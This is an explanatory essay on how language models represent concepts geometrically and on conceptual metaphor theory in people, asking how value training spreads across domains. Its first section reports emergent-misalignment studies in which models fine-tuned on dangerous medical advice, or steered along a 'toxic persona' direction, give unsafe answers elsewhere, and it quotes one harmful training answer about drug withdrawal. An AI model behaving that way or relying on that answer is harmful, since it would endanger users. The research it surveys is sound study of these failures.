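# Shared geometric representations across domains and what they predict about how trained values generalize

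## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then train it further to be helpful, accurate and unwilling to give dangerous instructions. This further training can cover only a small part of what people will later ask, so developers depend on its effects carrying over to everything else. One explanation of how this happens is geometric. A model represents concepts as positions and directions in a high-dimensional space, and concepts from quite different areas of life may have related positions there. If they do, training in one area could also shift concepts in others.

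Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on medical questions paired with dangerous answers. One answer told a methamphetamine user that withdrawal is often mild and needs no professional support. They then asked the models about DIY jobs such as wiring, plumbing and home repair, which the training data did not cover, and had another language model judge the answers. Models trained on bad medical advice gave unsafe DIY answers more often than models trained on good medical advice, by 34 to 96 percentage points depending on the comparison. Under a stricter scoring rule, which counts only plainly misaligned answers, the gap stayed below 10 points and at its smallest was zero.

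Drug withdrawal has no bearing on how to replace a socket, so what inside the model could link the two? Broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is usually called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) noted that people describe such training (for example, "producing insecure code") in different words from its result ("being generally evil"). They inferred that everyday descriptions miss part of what training does to a model's internal representations, and that the place to look is inside the model.

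### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and each layer adjusts every list based on the text before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token it could produce next. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of text.

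Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. An activation usually has thousands of numbers, so it fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the rules for distances and angles stay the same. A direction is a line through this space along which some concept increases or decreases. For instance, moving a sentence's activation one way along a kind–cruel direction would bring it closer to the activations of sentences about kindness.

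The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts in this way. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), its proponents apply it to simple concepts such as sentiment and complex ones such as truthfulness or political ideology. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are. Ideally, the directions for different concepts would also be at right angles, so that changing one would not affect the others, but this is rarely fully true in real models.

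The measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, which come from Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and beautiful–ugly is the direction (3, 4) and kind–cruel is (4, 3). The top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the two directions nearly coincide. If wet–dry is (−4, 3), its cosine with beautiful–ugly is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, which means they are at a right angle. The opposite of beautiful–ugly, (−3, −4), has a cosine of −1 with it. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (6, 8) would give the same results as (3, 4).

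Even a small cosine between two directions can be meaningful in a high-dimensional space, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of size 1/√d, which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Real activations do not fill their space evenly, which raises the cosines that chance can produce, so careful studies also compare their results with random or shuffled controls. Still, a model has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, yet *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports substantial overlap between many everyday concepts.

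### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts that express a concept and texts that do not, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Suppose sentences about kind acts average (5, 5) in the toy model and sentences about cruel acts average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 3), the kind–cruel direction used above.

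Anything else that separates the two groups of examples also remains in the direction, which is a real worry for moral concepts. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built a moral direction from 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 of bad ones, and they acknowledge that moral wrongs are also unpleasant to read about. They therefore tested the direction on 464 new moral scenarios that people had already rated. They projected each scenario onto the direction, measuring how far along it the scenario's activation lies. These positions correlated with the human ratings but not with ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, so the direction was not picking up just any scale.

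Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. They adjust the weights until the probe sorts labelled examples correctly, and the resulting list of weights is a direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe may do well simply by memorising which words carry which label. Researchers therefore run control tasks in which they give words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the concept.

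### Testing whether the model uses it

Even a valid and accurate probe shows only that information about a concept is present in a model's activations. Later layers may not use that information, and in that case changing it would no more affect the output than moving a barometer's needle would change the weather. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene in the model while it runs and observe what it does.

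One intervention is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activation, h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction (called a steering vector when used this way) and α is the strength of the push. Steering leaves the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, unchanged. In their medical case, Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted a badly trained model's average activation on good medical advice from its average on bad medical advice, then added the difference to the activations of the original, well-behaved model. The original model began to give unsafe answers, most of all when they steered at a middle layer.

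A push of length 1 along one direction also shifts the reading on another by the cosine between them. In the toy model, a push of 1 towards beautiful moves the kind–cruel reading by 0.96 and leaves the wet–dry reading unchanged. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether a model's answers shift in the same way. When they pushed the model's vector for "winter" towards beautiful and asked whether winter was more kind or more cruel, its answers shifted towards kind. Across many words and 28 scales, such off-target effects (changes in one attribute caused by intervening on another) grew in proportion to the cosine.

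Ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction, which makes the reading on that direction zero. It tests whether a behaviour ordinarily depends on the direction, whereas steering shows that the direction can produce the behaviour. For example, an activation at (5, 5) has a reading of 7 on the kind–cruel direction, and ablation moves it to (−0.6, 0.8), where the reading is 0. Subtracting twice as much changes the reading to −7. Cho and colleagues needed this doubled form because single ablation gave unreliable results, though they are not certain why. With it, they lowered the correlation between one Qwen model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

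A probe can read information from a model's activations that has little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how closely each matched the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12 per cent of the top features ranked near the top both times. Removing features from this shared group flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for matching the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

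Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined why a direction that researchers have located may fail to steer. Over 50 concepts and four families of models, they found that three conditions must hold together:

- later layers have to be sensitive to movement along the direction;
- the context has to make words for the concept at least somewhat likely already;
- the direction has to point towards the concept in that particular context.

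The effect fell by 84 per cent when sensitivity was low, and by 95 per cent when the context gave the concept little support. A badly oriented direction could even suppress its own concept. On this account, a direction's effect depends on both the direction and the context, so a successful test on one set of prompts does not show what will happen on another.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and value training

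Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text. A training program makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Whatever arrangement of concepts the model acquires at this stage comes from how the text uses them, since nobody separately teaches it what a concept such as kindness means.

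Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. It is part of what developers call post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used.

Value training is meant to change what a model favours, refuses or recommends. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, make the preferred answer in a pair more likely, or let the model try answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, in which developers combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning to instil safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. Programs can check few of these, so the developers also used written rubrics and reward models calibrated to human judgements.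 They found that the four aims often conflicted, since safety can require a refusal where instruction-following requires an answer. Training on bad medical advice is also value training, but with a harmful aim. Researchers use it because they can easily see when its effects spread beyond medical advice.

Value generalization is how the effects of value training carry over to situations and values absent from the training data. It can be desirable. For example, a developer who teaches a model honesty with a few thousand examples relies on the model also being honest in situations those examples don't cover.

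### The argument from shared structure

The geometric explanation of value generalization has four steps.

1. **Models represent different domains with shared structure.** A domain is a connected field of concepts, such as temperature, war, argument or moral conduct. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, report that a model arranges words for states of water much as it arranges temperatures in Celsius, and words for argument much as it arranges words for war. "Shared" can mean that two domains use the same direction, or the same few dimensions, or only the same pattern of relations.

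2. **Moral and social concepts are part of that structure.** Kozlowski and colleagues found that three dimensions hold 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in how models place words on 28 scales, which include kind–cruel and foolish–wise alongside soft–hard. In the models that Cho and colleagues examined, moral goodness overlapped with the correctness of a sentence's grammar and the price of an object.

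3. **Behaviour depends on the structure, and value training moves a model along it.** Training changes parameters, and the changed parameters give the same text a different activation. The step holds that this shift follows directions the model already had. Wang and colleagues found a direction, which they labelled a "toxic persona", that became more active after training on bad advice; pushing an untouched model along it produced misbehaviour, and pushing a misbehaving model back suppressed it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the experimenters blocked a subspace (the flat region that a few directions span) throughout fine-tuning. Broad misbehaviour did not form, whereas blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent.

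4. **So value training spreads along the structure.** A lesson taught in one domain moves the model along directions that other domains also use, and behaviour changes there as well. Cho and colleagues come close to stating this outright. They suspect that harmful fine-tuning alters or flips value directions which lay close together beforehand, and that it spreads for that reason. They offer this as a hypothesis for future work.

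People draw two conclusions from the argument. One is that developers can forecast the spread by measuring the structure before they train. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before any harmful training, how far a model's activation on each of various questions lay from its average activation on the training prompts. After training, questions closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect reversal of order). The researchers computed it on groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out individual exceptions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well-behaved the answers would be afterwards. Li and colleagues defend forecasting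 but deny that one general direction of misalignment applies to every training set, so this conclusion does not require a single shared axis.

The other conclusion is that trained values are fragile, because changing one also changes others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured how training or prompting a model towards one value, such as security, altered its judgements about the rest. They count every unintended change as a drawback, even a welcome one, because the developer did not choose it. They use the term "entangled alignment regime" for cases where many values change together, which they regard as a risk to the developer's control over the model. On this view, a developer who corrects one fault may disturb a value that was sound, and testing only the corrected value would not reveal it.

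## Conceptual metaphor and the evidence for it in people

Linguists have long argued that people understand some domains through the structure of others. English speakers call a kind person warm, a dishonest one crooked and a principled one upright, rarely noticing that these words also describe temperature, shape and posture. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that such expressions reflect how people think, and that abstract domains such as morality take much of their structure from physical ones. If so, a model trained on people's writing could have learned the same links.

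### Mappings between domains

In *Metaphors We Live By* (2003), first published in 1980, Lakoff and Johnson begin with how English speakers talk about arguments. People attack positions, defend claims, gain ground, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson hold that the war metaphor also shapes how people argue. They ask readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the participants aim for a balanced performance. Its members would argue so differently that outsiders might not recognise it as arguing.

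Lakoff and Johnson call this a conceptual metaphor, a systematic mapping from a source domain (war) to a target domain (argument). Linguists write the names of such mappings in capitals, as in ARGUMENT IS WAR, but the mapping itself is a set of correspondences between items in the two domains. Lakoff (1992), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, listed the correspondences in LOVE IS A JOURNEY:

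- The lovers are the travellers, who "may have to go our separate ways".
- Their relationship is the vehicle, which can come off the track.
- Their shared goals are the destination, so a relationship without them isn't going anywhere.
- Their difficulties are obstacles, such as a long, bumpy road.

When people use a metaphor, they carry over reasoning along with the words. Suppose a couple say they are stuck. Travellers in a stuck car can try to get it moving, stay in it and go nowhere, or get out and leave it. Replacing the car with the relationship and the destination with the couple's goals gives the couple's choices: they can repair the relationship, remain in it without reaching their goals, or end it. Lakoff counts this transfer of inferences as evidence for the mapping from journeys to love. He also points out that listeners immediately understand new expressions that fit the mapping,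 such as a song lyric about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love.

A mapping carries over only part of the source. For example, someone who gives away information still has it, unlike someone who gives away a book. Lakoff explains such limits with his Invariance Principle, under which a mapping preserves the basic spatial layout of the source as far as the target's own structure permits. People know independently of the metaphor that telling a fact does not erase it from the teller's memory, and this knowledge keeps them from inferring that the teller has lost it. So even on Lakoff's account, the target has some structure that does not come from the source.

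The spatial layout consists of image schemas, which are simple recurring patterns such as containers, paths, forces and balance. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, the coin is in the bag. Lakoff argues that people use the same container pattern for categories. If Socrates is in the category of men, and men are in the category of mortals, then Socrates is in the category of mortals. Paths supply a pattern for quantities. A driver halfway along a road has passed every earlier point and none of the later ones. Similarly, someone with $50 has $40 but not $60.

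The choice of source can affect what people conclude about the target. Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of taxes in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*. Someone who thinks of tax as a heavy load will look for ways to lighten it, whereas someone who thinks of it as an investment in the community will ask what it returns.

### How experience could produce the mappings

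Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, say that the concepts up–down, in–out and near–far emerge directly from experience and are not metaphorical. A primary metaphor links a physical concept like these with a more subjective one because people repeatedly experience the two together. For example, pouring more water into a glass raises the level, which leads to the metaphor MORE IS UP. Affection often comes with the warmth of another person's body, which leads to AFFECTION IS WARMTH.

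In *Conceptual Metaphor*, an essay for the website Edge, Lakoff writes that people learn hundreds of primary metaphors in this way before they learn any metaphorical language. He describes them as links between brain regions that are often active at the same time. In 1992 he had more cautiously called these explanations plausible accounts rather than scientific results. They do make one firm prediction, which is that a language may lack MORE IS UP but should not have LESS IS UP, because nobody grows up seeing piles shrink as people add to them.

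People experience height in several ways, and the resulting metaphors can conflict. Lakoff and Johnson trace HAPPY IS UP to the erect posture of cheerful people and MORE IS UP to piles and containers. When the crime rate goes up, "up" means more, and the result is bad. A matter that is "up in the air" is unknown, which is unrelated to being good or plentiful. So the theory allows different domains to draw on different aspects of height, and it does not imply that quantity, happiness and virtue all lie along one vertical scale in the mind.

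### Moral and social metaphors

Lakoff and Johnson explain GOOD IS UP by noting that happiness, health, life and control, which make up most of what is good for a person, are all thought of as up. For VIRTUE IS UP, they suggest that people also think of society as a person, and that virtuous acts are up because they serve that person's well-being. *Obtaining help by standing higher* suggests a different origin, in infancy, when the adult who cares for a child usually appears above it. Both explanations are plausible, and examples from language cannot show which is right.

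In a more systematic survey, *Spatial Subsystem of Moral Metaphors* (2016), Yu, Wang and He searched a large collection of American English for five pairs of spatial metaphors for morality that Yu had earlier identified in Chinese. They found examples of all five.

| Spatial contrast | Moral contrast | English examples |
|---|---|---|
| High–low | Noble–base | Moral high ground, moral low ground |
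| Upright–tilted | Honest and impartial–dishonest and partial | Morally upright, slanted coverage |
| Level–unlevel | Fair–unfair | On the level, an unlevel playing field |
| Straight–crooked | Honest and just–dishonest and unjust | The straight and narrow, a crooked path |
| Big–small | Noble–mean | A big heart, a small mind |

Chinese and English are unrelated, so the match is less likely to be a purely local convention. But a search for expressions that fit a mapping cannot show how often speakers go against it, as they do with "high treason" or "a great evil". Yu and colleagues accept that linguistic evidence alone cannot prove that people have conceptual metaphors.

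Yu and colleagues also break some of the metaphors into simpler parts. They analyse MORAL IS BIG as the literal belief that moral conduct is good for the public, combined with the primary metaphor GOOD IS BIG. In their analysis, morality inherits its link with size because it is one kind of goodness. Whether such a link is direct or inherited also matters for language models, since a model could place moral words near words for large things only because both are near words for good things.

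People also talk about morality as purity, as in clean records, dirty tricks and a stained reputation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Metaphors We Moralize By* lists this metaphor alongside morality as a boundary, which wrongdoers transgress, and as an inner essence, as when someone is rotten to the core. Warmth metaphors apply more to social life than to right and wrong. Lakoff observes that when someone calls Sally a block of ice, listeners infer that she is unaffectionate and also that she won't soften quickly, because ice takes time to warm. People talk about power in terms of height and size, as when someone has control over others, rises to the top or falls from power. Lakoff and Johnson say this is because larger people tend to be stronger and the winner of a fight usually ends up on top.

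Lakoff (1995), in *Metaphor, Morality, and Politics*, estimates that people use about two dozen metaphors for morality. One of the most prominent is accounting, in which people treat well-being as wealth, so a benefit is a gain and a harm is a loss. A person who helps someone can therefore expect repayment, and a person who harms someone owes a debt, which they can settle through compensation or punishment. Hence criminals "pay their debt to society", and a victim may forgive the debt instead of collecting it.

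Cultures differ in how much they rely on accounting metaphors for morality. People in the modern West tend to picture human rights as possessions that others owe them. In a proposal described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Edward Slingerland notes that Chinese moral language more often uses metaphors of bounded space, and suggests describing rights as rights of way, paths along which a person may move without interference.

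Lakoff applies the theory to American politics through a metaphor of the nation as a family. As The Ethics Centre explains it, the state corresponds to the parents and the citizens to the children. On Lakoff's account, conservatives start from a Strict Father, who sets rules and uses discipline to raise self-reliant children. They want a small government because a father should not meddle once his children have grown up. Progressives start from a Nurturant Parent, who protects children and teaches them empathy, so they favour welfare programmes and regulation. The two models make sense of positions that otherwise seem unrelated. But someone who values discipline might reach the same political opinions by applying that value to both families and governments, without reasoning from one to the other.

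### Experiments that do not rely on figures of speech

If metaphors shape thought, physical and moral concepts should interact even when nobody is using a figure of speech. Meier and Robinson (2004), in *Why the Sunny Side Is Up*, timed how quickly people judged positive and negative words shown at the top or bottom of a screen. People judged positive words faster at the top and negative words faster at the bottom.

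Meier, Sellbom and Wygant (2007) extended the work to morality in *Failing to Take the Moral High Ground*. They used an implicit association test, in which people sort two sets of items with the same two keys. If someone sorts faster when "moral" and "up" share a key than when "moral" and "down" do, the experimenters infer that the person associates morality with height. People generally showed this association, but it was weaker in those with more psychopathic traits.

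*A Dual Mechanism of Cognition and Emotion in Processing Moral-Vertical Metaphors* (Zhai, Guo and Lu, 2018) reports three experiments with the same kind of test. The link between morality and height was stronger for words with a stronger moral meaning and for words with a stronger emotional charge. *Small means immoral?* reports a similar pattern for size, with people responding faster to moral words in large type and to immoral words in small type.

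These timing differences could arise even if morality had no special connection with space. People may treat one end of any scale as its positive or default end, as with up, large and good, and they would then respond faster whenever two default ends appear together. The pleasantness of the words could produce the same result, since most moral words are pleasant and most immoral ones are not.

To look for shared coding in the brain, Wang, Qian and Cai (2025), in *Mapping the mind's landscape*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record patterns of brain activity for vertical positions and for moral and immoral words. A classifier trained to tell up from down could also tell moral words from immoral ones, and a classifier trained on the words could tell up from down. Most of this overlap was independent of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, and the researchers concluded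 that a general sense of positive and negative could not explain it. They could also decode morality from brain areas that do not handle space, so height is at most part of what the brain represents about a moral concept.

Like a probe on a language model, such a classifier cannot show that the brain uses information about height to make moral judgements. To test that, experimenters have to change a person's physical experience and see whether social or moral judgement changes with it. Several well-known experiments in the 2000s did so and reported large effects.

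In *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, Williams and Bargh (2008) had 41 people briefly hold a cup of hot or iced coffee and then rate the personality of someone described on paper. Those who had held the hot cup rated the person as warmer. In a second experiment, 53 people handled a hot or cold therapeutic pad, and those with the hot pad more often chose a reward for a friend over one for themselves.

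Neither result has replicated. Lynott and colleagues (2014) repeated the pad experiment with 861 people across three laboratories and found no effect. Chabris and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, repeated both experiments with 128 and 177 people, and kept the staff who dealt with participants from knowing which condition each was in. They found correlations between warmth and the outcome of −0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 in the original experiments.

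The experiments on washing have also replicated poorly. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), in *With a Clean Conscience*, showed people a disgusting film clip and then had some of them wash their hands. Those who washed judged moral wrongs less severely. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated the experiment with 126 people instead of 43. The difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations in the original experiment, which is large, and 0.01 in the replication.

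Zhong and Liljenquist (2006), in *Washing Away Your Sins*, had tested the opposite direction, from morality to cleanliness. They asked people to recall a good or bad deed and then offered them a free antiseptic wipe or a pencil. Of those who had recalled a bad deed, 67 per cent took the wipe, compared with 33 per cent of those who had recalled a good one. In another experiment, people copied out a story about helping or sabotaging a colleague, and those who copied the sabotage story found cleaning products more desirable. Earp and colleagues (2014) repeated the copying experiment with larger samples in Britain, the United States and India, and found no effect in any of the three countries.

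Lakoff's Edge essay cites the washing results as confirmation that people understand morality as purity, but those results no longer support that claim. The failed replications do not refute the theory, since a metaphorical mapping could organise long-term knowledge even if holding a warm cup does not change how people judge others. They do remove the best evidence that physical experience alters moral and social judgement from moment to moment. The remaining evidence is of association, in reaction times and patterns of brain activity.

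### Murphy's objection

In *Cognition* in 1996, the psychologist Gregory Murphy proposed another possible explanation for the association, which is that the two domains may simply have similar structure. A love affair and a journey both begin, take time, meet obstacles and sometimes end early. People could learn all this about love from love affairs rather than from journeys, then notice the resemblance and use travel words because they are convenient.

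Murphy (1996), in *On metaphoric representation*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the strong version, people have no separate concept of love and understand it only by referring to journeys. In the weak version, they have a separate concept, but the metaphor has given it the structure of a journey. Murphy argued that the strong version is not fully coherent, and that the weak one is possible but faces serious problems.

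*The Murphy/Gibbs debate* (2011), a summary of the exchange that followed, sets out Murphy's reasons for opposing the strong version. He argued that people must block many false inferences from a metaphor. For example, nobody thinks a relationship needs petrol, and people must already know something about relationships to reject that idea.

His main complaint about the weak version was that it is circular. Linguists cite journey words as evidence that people think of love as a journey, then explain the words by saying that people think of it that way. Only evidence from outside language can avoid this circularity. Calling an expression a metaphor can also assume the conclusion. "Inflation is rising" is metaphorical if "rise" refers only to physical movement, but the word may have a broader meaning that covers any increase.

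Murphy also asked how people choose among competing metaphors. English speakers describe love as a journey, an opponent, a unity, a hidden object, a valuable commodity and a form of madness. These metaphors support different inferences, so something other than the metaphors must determine which one applies.

Raymond Gibbs, a psychologist who defends the theory, replied that people build temporary concepts in working memory as they need them. Someone can therefore think of love as a journey today and as madness tomorrow without contradiction. This answers the problem of competing metaphors, but it is hard to reconcile with Lakoff's description of LOVE IS A JOURNEY as a fixed part of the conceptual system.

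Lakoff had already considered a version of the similarity view in 1992 and rejected it because of the words people use. In "John is ahead of Bill in intelligence," "ahead" is a spatial word that originally referred to the direction of a person's head. If paths and scales were merely two examples of one abstract pattern, he argued, "ahead" would have to be neutral between them, which he considered bizarre. Similarity by itself also doesn't explain why people describe intelligence in terms of paths but seldom the reverse, since similarity has no direction.

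This is a good argument about where the words came from, but a weaker one about how people think now, because a word can keep its old form long after speakers have stopped relying on its first meaning. The one-way pattern could also come from speakers' tendency to explain unfamiliar or invisible things through familiar ones. That tendency would affect which comparisons they make, but it would not show that the concept of intelligence is built out of paths.

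### Aligning structures

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains how comparing two domains could produce new knowledge even if the target already has some structure. It treats each domain as a set of objects and the relations between them. A person first aligns the relations that match, pairing each object with at most one counterpart and favouring relations that form a connected system over isolated similarities. The person can then carry further relations over from the source, which Gentner calls the base, to the target.

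People can think about wrongdoing in terms of debt. A loan creates an obligation that ends with repayment, much as an injury creates one that ends when the wrongdoer makes amends. The lender corresponds to the victim and the borrower to the wrongdoer, even though the loan was voluntary and the injury was not. Someone can then extend the comparison by reasoning that, because unpaid debts gather interest, a wrong may grow worse the longer the wrongdoer leaves it. They can still reject this inference if it conflicts with what they know about wrongdoing.

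In *Metaphor and Knowledge Change*, Gentner and Wolff call carrying knowledge from one domain to another "projection". They say a metaphor can also change what a person knows by drawing attention to some existing knowledge, redescribing it so that it matches better, or restructuring it. On this account, people first find a similarity between two domains and may then borrow from one to understand the other. The theory therefore allows for both Lakoff's mappings and Murphy's parallels, and which description fits can vary between pairs of domains.

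A metaphor may also stop being a comparison with repeated use. Gentner and Bowdle (2001), in *Convention, Form, and Figurative Language Processing*, argue that every metaphor involves aligning two structures, but that what people do next depends on how familiar the source term's figurative sense is and on how the sentence is phrased. Readers have to compare the two things when a metaphor is new. After many such uses, the source word acquires a second, more abstract meaning, and readers can place the target in the category it names. "Crooked" now has "dishonest" as an ordinary sense, and people don't have to picture a bent line to understand it.

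Researchers disagree about whether familiar metaphors still call their sources to mind. Keysar, Shen, Glucksberg and Horton (2000) had people read short passages that ended in a new metaphor. New expressions from the same source earlier in the passage helped people understand the final metaphor, but familiar ones did not. Later experiments found that familiar expressions can help if they use the same source term. People may therefore draw on the source for some conventional metaphors and not for others.

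### What the accounts predict

If a target domain borrows its structure from a source domain, it depends on that source. For example, if people understand affection through warmth, then changing how they represent warmth should change how they reason about affection. The reverse need not hold, because in Lakoff's theory mappings run only from source to target. Yu and colleagues accept that mappings run one way, but say that the underlying experiences are linked in both directions, so thinking about wrongdoing could also make people want to wash. A theory that allows effects in both directions is harder to test, because an effect in either direction would support it.

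If warmth and affection only have parallel structure, hot would relate to cold as loving relates to unloving, but changing one domain would not change the other. If the link is now a matter of ordinary word senses, the overlap should be strongest for terms used in both domains, such as "warm" and "cold", and weaker for terms used in only one, such as "boiling point" and "fondness".

A language model has no body, so it cannot have learned primary metaphors from bodily experience. It has learned from text in which people use the same words for temperature and affection, so under any of the three accounts it would represent the two domains in similar ways. Measuring the similarity therefore cannot settle which account is right. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot reveal a one-way dependence. To test for one, a researcher would have to alter the model's representation of warmth,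 check what happens to its judgements of affection, and then do the reverse. If the domains are only parallel, neither change should affect the other domain, and training a model in one would give no reason to expect new behaviour in the other.

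## What it means for two domains to share geometry

A language model trained on people's writing should represent affection and warmth alike, whether affection borrows its structure from warmth or only parallels it. Two domains can be alike in at least four ways: they can use the same direction, vary within the same subspace, have the same arrangement, or be interchangeable in use. Each relation has its own test, and a pair of domains can pass one and fail another.

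### Four relations and their tests

Two domains share a direction if corresponding differences in them point the same way. To test this for temperature and affection, a researcher could use the difference of means to find a cold–hot direction and an unloving–loving direction, then compute the cosine between them. A cosine near 1 would mean that representations shift in nearly the same direction from cold to hot as from unloving to loving.

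The cosine between two directions depends on the space used to measure it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Llama model represents "above" and "below" as opposite directions. At layer 24, the direction for "above" and the reverse of the direction for "below" had a cosine of 0.45 in the full activation space. When the researchers kept only the few dimensions in which the spatial relations varied most, the cosine was 0.98. For "in front" and "behind", it rose from 0.11 to 0.995. Reducing the space can remove irrelevant variation, but it also makes large cosines more likely by chance. Two random directions in three dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.58 in absolute value, far higher than in the full space.

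The items in a domain usually vary in more than one way. Temperature words differ in how hot a temperature they describe and in whether they describe weather, food or a fever. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a domain's activations vary most, and the first few of these directions span the domain's subspace. Two domains share a subspace if their subspaces are the same or nearly the same.

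Researchers compare subspaces through their principal angles. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The second is the smallest between lines at right angles to the first pair, and so on until the dimensions run out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, average the squared cosines of all k angles:

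overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles in every dimension. The floor and a wall of a room meet along one line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is 0.5. Two random subspaces of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions overlap by k/d on average, which is about 0.05 for 200 dimensions out of 4,096.

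Two domains can share a subspace without sharing a direction, just as north–south and east–west streets lie on the same flat map but cross at right angles.

Two domains share geometry if the concepts in each stand in the same relations to one another, even if the domains lie in different parts of the space. The idea comes from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who considered in 1970 how a mental representation could resemble what it represents. They argued that the representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this second-order isomorphism because the resemblance is between two sets of relations.

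To test for it, a researcher measures the distance between every pair of concepts in one domain, does the same for the corresponding pairs in the other, and ranks each list from shortest to longest. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, used this measure to compare language models with people. For colours, they set the distances between a model's activations against people's judgements of how similar the colours are, and found the closest agreement at intermediate layers.

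This method never directly compares activations across the two systems. *Representational geometry*, a review of its use in neuroscience, points out that researchers can therefore compare a brain with a computer model without matching neurons to units. They do have to know which concepts in the two sets correspond. Procrustes analysis needs the same correspondence and is stricter. It shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch, so exact proportions count as well as order.

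The fourth relation is interchangeability in use, which means that one domain's activations or directions can replace the other's and have the same effect on the model's output. For example, a researcher could add the cold–hot direction to the activation for a sentence about an unloving parent and check whether the model goes on to describe the parent as more loving. The effect should be close to that of the affection direction and much larger than that of a random direction of the same length. Even a cosine of 1 between the two directions does not guarantee this result, because a direction's effect also depends on the context, as Shafran and Geva found.

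### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and it represents three temperatures and three attitudes as follows.

| Temperature | Activation | Attitude | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | (1, 0) | Hostile | (0, 1) |
| Cool | (2, 0) | Polite | (0, 2) |
| Hot | (5, 0) | Loving | (0, 5) |

Freezing is 1 from cool, cool is 3 from hot, and freezing is 4 from hot. The distances between the corresponding attitudes are also 1, 3 and 4. The ranks match, so Σd² is 0 and the rank correlation is 1. The two domains share their geometry completely by this test.

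However, the direction from freezing to hot is (4, 0), and the direction from hostile to loving is (0, 4). Their cosine is (4×0 + 0×4)/(4×4) = 0. Each domain varies along a single line, and the only principal angle between the two lines is 90°, so the subspace overlap is also 0. By these tests, the domains are entirely separate.

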